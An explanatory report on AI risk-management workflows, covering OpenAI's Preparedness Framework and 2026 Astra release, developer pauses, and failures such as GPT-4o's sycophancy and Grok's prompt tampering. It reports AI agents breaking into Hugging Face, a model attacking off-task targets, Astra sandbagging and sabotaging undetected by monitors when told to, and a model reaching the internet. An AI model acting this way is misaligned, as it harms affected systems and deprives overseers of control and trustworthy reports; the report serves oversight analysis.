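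In the survey, 70% of respondents had experienced problems with a system in use, most often a decline in the model's performance. Most preferred automated monitoring, but many still checked systems by hand because automation was too complex or did not suit their needs. Naveed and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in production had no monitoring.

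Foalem and colleagues also surveyed contributors to their 85 projects in early 2024, but only 22 of the 2,735 people they emailed replied (0.8%). Most who replied were researchers, and only 12 people answered the question about logging. Their comments can therefore only illustrate a problem, without showing how common it is.

The focus groups give the clearest picture of who does what. Data engineers usually check the quality of the source data, and machine-learning teams monitor the model's predictions. Business staff often write the rules that turn a prediction into an action, and some also monitor the results. A participant at one bank estimated that it had about a hundred times as many rules as models. At that bank, a governance workflow that covered only the models would miss most of the logic that decides what happens to a customer.

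### Where the links break

Nirujan and colleagues attribute the gap between designs and practice less to missing technology than to the difficulty of keeping it going in everyday work. The practitioner studies broadly support this, although the feature requests suggest that the tools are partly to blame. The obstacles do different damage depending on where in the workflow they arise:

| Obstacle | Link it breaks | How it might look at the invented bank |
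|---|---|---|
| Principles too vague to test | Risk mapping to testing | A register entry reads "treat customers fairly", and the testers do not know what to measure |
| Unclear ownership | Testing or monitoring to mitigation | The assistant's team finds wrong account data, but another team runs the database |
| Outdated documents | Mitigation to release and audit | The system's file still describes the old look-up tool |
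| Late or missing outcome data | Monitoring to risk mapping | The bank never learns whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid |
| Alert fatigue | Monitoring to mitigation | Staff mute the alarm that would have reported a leak |

Engineers cannot tell from a vague principle such as "fairness" what to measure or which result should trigger action, and colleagues may interpret it differently. In five of Leest and colleagues' seven focus groups, people judged whether outputs were correct partly from unwritten knowledge. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". This can work while a colleague with the relevant knowledge is checking the outputs, but it leaves testers without a defined test to run before the next release.

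Two of the groups had turned some of this knowledge into rules. One team knew that its model should give a positive prediction in about 5% of cases, so it would treat a jump to 20% as a sign of a problem with the model or the population it served. Even such a rule can be contentious, because data scientists may call a model correct if its predictions match the true frequency of an event, while managers want it to trigger a steady number of actions. A team has to resolve this disagreement before it can set a threshold.

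In the focus groups, individual tasks often had an owner, but responsibility between teams was unclear. Participants in four groups said that gaps in monitoring, especially where one team's system fed another's, left them unable to tell what an alert meant. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the system that brought in its source data.

Two groups had maps, generated automatically, of how data moved through their systems. A team used one of these maps to quickly find the filter that had reduced its sample. Such a map can show where a fault started, but a manager still has to give someone the time and authority to fix it. When Foalem and colleagues asked whether logging supported responsible AI, one respondent answered, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing."

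Outdated documentation was a problem before the current generation of AI systems. Nirujan and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which documentation was worse when people with different levels of technical knowledge shared responsibility for it. They also describe DocML, a tool that Bhat and colleagues (2023) proposed as a remedy. It works inside JupyterLab, a program in which many data scientists write code. DocML links passages of documentation to the code they describe and prompts developers to fill in missing information as they work. This still makes sense because a developer who has just changed a model knows more about the change than someone who writes it up months later.

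Accurate records can also go unused. Participants in the focus groups generally had the version history of their code and settings, but it wasn't connected to their alerts. One said that the team tracked versions but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with a sudden change in the data. In another group, it took a few months to notice that a filter had removed a quarter of the data, although the filter was visible in the code the whole time.

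Teams can check a model's predictions only if they learn the actual outcomes. Four groups tracked outcomes such as sales or prevented losses, and four described obstacles to doing so, including long delays and products with no way to collect customers' feedback. Sometimes acting on a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. If a hospital treats a patient whom a model has flagged as high-risk, and the patient stays well, the staff cannot tell whether the treatment worked or the warning was false.

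One solution is to make predictions for a small random group without acting on them. Two of the focus groups did this, but in two others regulation or the risk of losses ruled it out. It can also be slow. Suppose the invented bank's credit model rejects 1,000 applicants a month and the bank lends to 20 of them at random. If five default, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate among all rejected applicants runs from about 9% to 49%. The bank would wait months for this rough estimate and lose money on the five loans. A team that cannot run such a test has little basis for adding entries to the risk register or removing them.

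**Alert fatigue.** Respondents told Naveed and colleagues that alert thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue. For example, if a bank monitored 200 measures and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, staff would receive about two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If there were one real fault a month, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be worth acting on.

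One of the teams in the focus groups reduced false alarms by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as missing data and a shift in predictions. If the bank grouped its 200 measures into 100 pairs and the false alarms were independent, it would get false alarms from both measures in a pair on the same day only about four times a year. Real signals are seldom independent, so the improvement would be smaller. The bank would also miss any fault that affected only one measure.

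There is little evidence on how often alert fatigue makes people stop responding. Participants in two of the seven focus groups mentioned many false positives. According to Nirujan and colleagues, a 2026 paper by the same team, *Machine Learning Observability in Practice*, found that repeated alerts with no clear action can reduce trust and lead some teams to ignore or disable their monitoring. Having an ignored or disabled monitor would be worse than having none, since a manager might still believe that the system was being monitored.

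### Who can stop a release

The practitioner studies cover live systems in much more detail than the decision to release them. The survey by Naveed and colleagues covered problems with systems in use, as well as monitoring, its difficulties and possible improvements, and the focus groups discussed incidents. Neither study was designed to establish who can refuse a release or how often a bad test result leads someone to do so.

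The closest evidence from public code concerns infrastructure. Opdebeeck and colleagues closely examined 70 repositories and found that about a third had policies that can reject software when it enters a computing cluster. They did not measure how often these policies rejected anything. Even a high number of rejections would not prove much, because developers might fix a small mistake and try again within minutes.

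An older case study dealt more directly with management decisions. According to a review by Nirujan and colleagues, Helmer and colleagues (2024) fitted a catalogue of audit criteria into a company's process for developing AI. They proposed stages of maturity, with more requirements to meet as a project approached production, so early experiments would need less paperwork than finished products. At a quality gate between stages, someone would have to decide whether the project could continue. Nirujan and colleagues do not report how often a gate held a project back.

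Better evidence probably exists inside companies. Leest and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare participants' accounts with dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets. With access to the tickets, a researcher could count how many alerts led to a change in the system and how many were closed without action. For releases, a researcher could similarly check every failed test over a year to find out whether the team fixed the system, changed the threshold, obtained an exception or released the system anyway.

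## How frontier developers describe their own release process

Frontier developers publish more about their release decisions than most of the teams in those studies, but they also choose what to publish. Many have a frontier safety policy, which sets out how the company tests its models for the most serious risks and what it will do about the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each have one.

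OpenAI's policy faced an unusually hard test in September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the policy's highest level of danger. OpenAI had paused some of the work on the model before releasing it. Almost everything known about the decision to release it comes from OpenAI's own documents.

### From a tracked risk to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts the workflow with three risks that the company tracks: help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. This list is in effect a company-wide risk register. OpenAI adds a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also studies five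 other areas, such as a model's ability to deliberately underperform in tests, but has set no thresholds for them.

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for each risk it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or could plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

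The tests begin with automated evaluations. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, and it can follow up with slower work such as expert attacks or laboratory studies. Testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The final finding rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not on the scores alone.

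A Capabilities Report presents the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. That report lists the ways the harm could occur, links each to specific safeguards, describes how well they work and estimates the residual risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate.

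The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, accepts the residual risk and decides whether to release, and can do so without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board may reverse a decision, and any employee can report a suspected violation. Under the 2011 bank guidance, by contrast, control staff were supposed to have the authority to restrict a model's use themselves.

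### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California's Act and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer document applies to less extreme events than the Preparedness Framework, using much the same cut-offs for deaths and damage as California's Act. It covers the four risks that the Code makes compulsory, including harmful manipulation.

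The return of manipulation shows that the law can affect what a company tracks. OpenAI's earlier policy covered persuasion, but the 2025 revision dropped it because persuasion did not meet the new criteria for severe harm. The second framework has three tiers for most risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that watching for influence campaigns after release may work better than testing the model beforehand. This is plausible, since a campaign may consist of posts that each look harmless. But the Code calls for measurable tiers for this risk too, and the version that the AI Office receives may contain them.

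The two frameworks divide the work as follows:

| | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | The same; the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees risk for EU purposes |
| Who can object | The Safety Advisory Group can advise against release; the board can reverse a decision; employees can report violations | The Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts can advise |
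| What triggers re-testing | A new frontier model, a major advance in agents used only by staff, a significant change in how people can use a model, or an unexpected jump in ability | A material change in the model or its use, or a serious incident; a check every six months on whether the report needs updating |
| What OpenAI publishes | Test findings and reasons for major releases, with redactions where necessary | System cards, which report a model's test results at launch; material changes to the framework, within 30 days |

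As an exception to the six-monthly check, OpenAI will not consider an update to a model's report necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This could apply much of the time for a company that releases models often, and customers may keep using the older model after the new one appears.

### What OpenAI found in Astra

On the night of 6 August, after several days of promising results from its Astra model in coding and cybersecurity, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and tests. It also voluntarily told the US government about the delay, according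 to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI was right to act before it had proof, given the size of the danger. Waiting would have left Astra for weeks under controls designed for a weaker model. This decision also fits the second framework, which notes that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

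OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company then looked for stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tests that ask a model to write attacks on known software flaws. But the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. During the tests, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

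Experts then tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In one, opening a file in the browser was enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, using the definition it had published in April 2025. The April text is public, so outsiders can confirm that OpenAI had not changed the definition.

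### How it justified the release

According to the same post, Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after first announcing its doubts.

OpenAI had to address the risk that a criminal or hostile government might use Astra to attack someone, and the risk that Astra might itself take an action nobody had authorised. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, added separate software to detect abuse, and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. It addressed unauthorised actions by training the model to respect restrictions and adding monitoring that can stop a task.

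In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, while Sol had refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. Suppose that each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is then

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

For Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and a request that gets past the refusals still has to get past the abuse detectors, so the true risk is probably much lower than 59%. The example still shows why OpenAI cannot rely on refusals alone. The Preparedness Framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but *Path to Astra* gives only the refusal rate, not the rate OpenAI had required, which a reader would need to judge the release.

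The tests for unauthorised action drew on the incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave Astra some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation those agents had been running, with targets nearby that it could attack instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests in which it had been told to develop attacks, while Astra never did. Here, a failure in use clearly led to a new test for the next model. However, the post does not state how many tests there were, and by the rule of three, even 100 tests in which Astra never went after the targets would be compatible with a rate of 3%.

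OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day.

The most worrying result in the same overview is that when testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The monitors rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, which Astra controls better than Sol does. OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

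This is a fair reply about how Astra tends to behave, but it leaves a problem for the release decision. The monitor is there for cases in which training has failed, and a model inclined to hide would be one of them. The Preparedness Framework recognises this problem, and OpenAI's case for its safeguards is supposed to hold up even if a model at High or above shows that it can undermine them. The overview promises further investigation and better ways to check a model's behaviour without reading its reasoning.

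When OpenAI released Astra, it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work, and planned to extend this access to more people who defend computer systems. The company also monitors every use in which the model can operate tools. It warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes the drawback for agencies and businesses that want to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

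Neither the overview nor *Path to Astra* reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or who made the final decision. Readers can see the evidence OpenAI selected and the conclusion it reached, but not whether anyone inside the company disagreed.

### What the monitoring costs

Monitoring a model of this kind takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system with several levels, in which simple detectors run continuously on the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators that examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

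For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This applies the fail-closed principle to a running system. If both steps took their full time, a model could continue for about an hour after the system first detected something wrong. That may be fast enough to stop a slow theft of data, but not an attack that takes minutes.

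OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies widely between tasks. Inference is the computing a model does to produce output, as opposed to the computing used to adjust it during training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the figure as "a fifth of the machine". If inference made up 60% of the computing in a training run, monitoring all of it would add about 12% to the total.

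That is still expensive, and a competitor that skipped the monitoring could train a similar model for less. The cost may also explain why OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, rather than applying it to every training run or test in which a model could use tools. According to Constantin, the model that broke out in July was not being monitored, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities. If a company bases its monitoring on such estimates, it will monitor too little whenever they are too low. OpenAI now requires monitoring for any model at least as capable as Sol during all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and all tests with tools.

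### The dispute over the preparedness team

The staff who assess these risks may have lost some of their independence just before the Astra decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI called the change streamlining before a stock market listing. Other coverage, including *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), relies on the same report and so adds little evidence.

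OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin points out that the two sides largely agree that senior staff are responsible for separate risks. They disagree about whether to call this arrangement a team.

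Who can see all the risks at once matters more to the workflow than the label does. Constantin argues that no single team now sees them all. OpenAI could answer that its head of safety does, and that the Safety Advisory Group still reviews the reports. Specialists inside the research teams may also learn of problems earlier than a separate team would. But staff who assess their own team's model have more reason to want it to pass, which is why the EU Code keeps the executive who monitors risk separate from research and product development. OpenAI has not published enough about its reporting lines to show whether the new arrangement is weaker.

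### Moving the checks into training

In 2025 OpenAI's workflow focused on the release decision. By late 2026 the company had started to add similar checks at earlier points.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of AI capability can bring unpredicted behaviour. Unlike an aircraft engineer, who can rely on known properties of metal, an AI developer has to argue about a model whose abilities are still changing during training. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acts against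 its developers' intentions. They were a first version, and OpenAI was still writing a framework to formalise them.

The November account divides the process into three stages. During research, OpenAI tries to contain the model. Before and during use by its own staff, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and watches it closely. When it releases the model to customers, it adds protection against misuse. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

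日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway. People can also order a stop, and the system then cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of the order. This limit does not include the time staff take to notice a problem and agree to act.

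For each stage, the main concern and the main decision are different:

| Stage | Main concern | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The model gets out of its test environment | May staff use it? |
| Staff use | The model takes harmful actions with access to company systems | May customers use it? |
| Public release | People misuse the model, or it acts without authority, at a much larger scale | Must OpenAI restrict or withdraw it? |

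This is a better design than a single review before release, because a model can cause harm long before it has any customers. But it is new, and OpenAI has not published how often a review has kept a model from advancing.

### The pauses of 2026

A company that stops work risks falling behind its competitors, so pauses are some of the best public evidence that safety findings affect decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced several pauses in 2026.

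| Company | What it paused or delayed | Stated reason | How it ended, or when it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | To strengthen its research systems after the Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new controls, from 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Tasks could resume once they met the controls |
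| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | To gather more evidence of safe behaviour and set higher security standards | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September | A research model had gained limited internet access | Ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, of its next model | To improve security and alignment | Delayed by at least six weeks, to January 2027 |
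| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse need to improve | When the filters are good enough |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced both of the company's delays on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that no incident had prompted the first delay.

Only the 7 August pause clearly followed from a threshold a company had set in advance. Two of OpenAI's other pauses came after something had gone wrong, and Anthropic's leaders chose their delays without a stated trigger. The companies seem willing to pause, but their published thresholds account for few of their pauses.

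The September pause also raises doubts about the August repairs. On 18 August OpenAI described new controls to keep risky work off the internet, designed so that no single failure would let a model through. Less than five weeks later, a research model had some internet access. It may have been running in an environment that OpenAI had not yet upgraded, since the company was still moving work to the new systems in August. If so, the controls were sound but not yet in place everywhere, which is a good reason to keep work paused until a re-test confirms the repair.

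The release hold at Anthropic is closer to an ordinary gate, because a weakness in a mitigation blocks a later stage. It would be a stronger gate if the company published the result its filters must achieve. Without that threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the hold ended because the filters improved or because the company needed the revenue. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed one of them.

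### Can a threshold bind the company that wrote it?

When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it explained that it was releasing models more often and so needed tests that it could run quickly, and that stronger models would require more planning. Besides dropping persuasion, it removed the levels "low" and "medium", which had not affected its decisions, and gave less priority to safety drills. OpenAI had more urgent reasons for the next revision, announced on 18 August 2026, citing the Hugging Face incident, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. It had also concluded that developing and testing models internally was becoming more dangerous.

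These are good reasons to update a policy. A company that kept its 2023 rules for its 2026 models would be less safe, and METR's comparison describes updates as a normal part of such policies. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed its policy because it learned something or because its old promise was inconvenient.

Astra tested two parts of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI kept its definition of Critical and accepted the unwelcome result of applying it. The rule about what to do next constrained the company much less. The framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but in August OpenAI paused only the work that failed its new controls and let some Astra training and testing continue.

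OpenAI could argue that this was consistent with the rule, because it announced stricter controls on the same day as its doubts. The framework requires only that the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, which it can do within a day. A critic could reply that a halt is meant to give the company time to work out what a new level of danger requires, and that OpenAI was still defining its security requirements over the following weeks. OpenAI's reading of the wording is defensible, but the critic's reading fits the rule's purpose better. Requiring an independent check of the safeguards before work resumed would have left less room for dispute.

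OpenAI also wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may have reached that level, OpenAI was still only planning the update. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, it was still working on rules for training. The framework's detailed examples of safeguards are for High models. OpenAI therefore appears to have written the standard for a Critical model while preparing one for release. Setting thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent this.

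Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. The rationale is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when criminals can use another. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. If every developer followed this rule, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to one another, because none could go below a competitor's level. But a single developer without the rule could still lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI's main posts on Astra don't invoke the clause.

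One remedy is for someone other than the developer to write the standard. OpenAI itself called in September for international approaches to determining when and how development should slow or stop. Until such a standard exists, a published threshold mainly makes it harder for a developer to change its mind. The developer has to revise the text publicly, and California's Act and OpenAI's own second framework both require a published justification. These requirements constrain a developer's decision to change a threshold much more than its decision that the safeguards tied to that threshold are good enough.

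### Staff use before release

Frontier developers use their own models for months before releasing them to customers, often to write code and do research. A model used this way can have access to source code, internal networks and powerful computers.

OpenAI's written rules only partly covered this kind of internal use. The 2025 framework applies to agents used only by staff if those agents substantially advance what AI can do. It also requires safeguards against unauthorised action before large-scale internal use of models rated High for cybersecurity capability. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models released to customers, but covers those used internally only "in some cases". A smaller model in a research test could fall outside both frameworks.

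In practice, too, OpenAI protected customers' use better than its own research. The company believes, based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face incident, that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI already had an effective mitigation but had not applied it to its own research, where the risk had seemed lower.

There are reasons not to apply exactly the same release gate to internal use. Researchers need versions of a model that do not refuse requests so that they can measure what an attacker might get from it. A company also knows its staff, can limit how many have access, and can monitor their work more closely than that of millions of customers. These arguments justify weaker protection against misuse by staff, but not against the model acting on its own. A version that does not refuse requests and is connected to internal systems needs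 stronger containment than the product customers eventually receive.

OpenAI had moved in this direction by the time it released Astra. Its steps to secure internal work included an evaluation of the model's behaviour that could block staff from using it, stricter isolation, and monitoring of everything the model did. In the November account, the review before staff use is a regular part of the process. Anthropic is experimenting with a simpler measure, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This gives testers time to find problems, but it helps only if the company is prepared to extend the wait when they do.

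The public still learns much less about internal deployment than about release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment that fits on one page, while its section on how well people can monitor the model is more than 25 pages long. The card also includes outside evaluations of the model's behavior by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But a system card comes out when the model is released. If a model failed the review before staff use and OpenAI abandoned it, there might be no card, and the clearest evidence that the review works would stay inside the company.

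## Failures in deployed systems and what they showed

A company can leave failures out of its account of its release process, but public failures are harder to omit and often force someone to explain which step went wrong. In four well-documented cases, the workflow broke at a different point each time. Three involved products in everyday use. In the fourth, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's live systems.

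### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

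OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before launch. Automated evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block launches. Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and studied their ratings and usage.

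OpenAI had in effect mapped the risk of sycophancy, but none of the launch tests tracked it. The company's published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good scores and a successful A/B test. It released the model because users in the trial liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

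The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-up ratings from users, and one change in the update rewarded the model in training for the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to earn these ratings would do well on the test whether or not its answers were good for people. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

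In OpenAI's defence, "slightly off" is a vague objection. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and has not said how many drew similar comments. If every update did, the testers' comments in April carried little information. But instead of either launching or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples, turned these into a quick test and compared the new version with the old one.

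Monitoring worked fairly well after the launch. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people only if staff had looked at more than user ratings while it was under way.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the quantitative results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The software developer Simon Willison had thought the company's first statement lacked detail, but he compared the longer review to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). The review is unusually candid, but it does not specify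 who can block a launch over a tester's impression or how strong that impression must be, so a future team under pressure could make the same choice.

### Changes to a live product

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. xAI called the change unauthorised. It admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

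xAI had a release gate, but at least one person could get around it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that the company had also blamed an earlier incident, in February, on an unauthorised modification. After that warning, whoever controlled access to the live instructions could have closed this route three months earlier.

After the May incident, xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing Grok's instructions without review, and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing the instructions on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online. Publishing them may help outsiders notice a bad edit, but only if the published text matches what the live product uses.

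On 8 July 2025 Grok failed again, this time posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. In an apology on X four days later, xAI traced the behaviour to an update to code that ran before the language model, and said the model had not changed. For 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok susceptible to the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI removed the code and reworked the surrounding system.

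xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. The May repair was meant to stop people from skipping review, which does little good if a reviewer approves a harmful change or if nobody tests its effect on Grok's answers. Sixteen hours is also a long time for a bot that posts in public, especially after a promise of constant monitoring.

A company that re-tests its product only when the model changes would have missed both problems. The invented bank's gate would have required new tests each time, because its hash covers instructions and code, but only if every change had to pass through the gate. The live service therefore needs to reject any instructions that lack a matching approval, so that an employee with access cannot bypass the gate by pasting in new ones.

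### A sepsis model that hospitals had not checked

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital records software, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

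In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). They found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

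MedCity News (2021) wrongly took the 0.63 to mean that the model classified 63% of patients correctly. Its practical performance was easier to see in the alerts. About 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis. The model caught 33% of these cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026). In 1,000 stays, that works out as follows:

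- 70 patients develop sepsis, of whom the model flags 23 and misses 47
- it also flags about 170 patients who do not have sepsis

Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so some of the model's apparent accuracy could have come from the doctor's judgement.

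Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it produces fewer false positives. The model would then have sent fewer alerts, but it would also have missed more cases. Changing the threshold also would not address the main criticism, because the area under the curve covers all possible thresholds.

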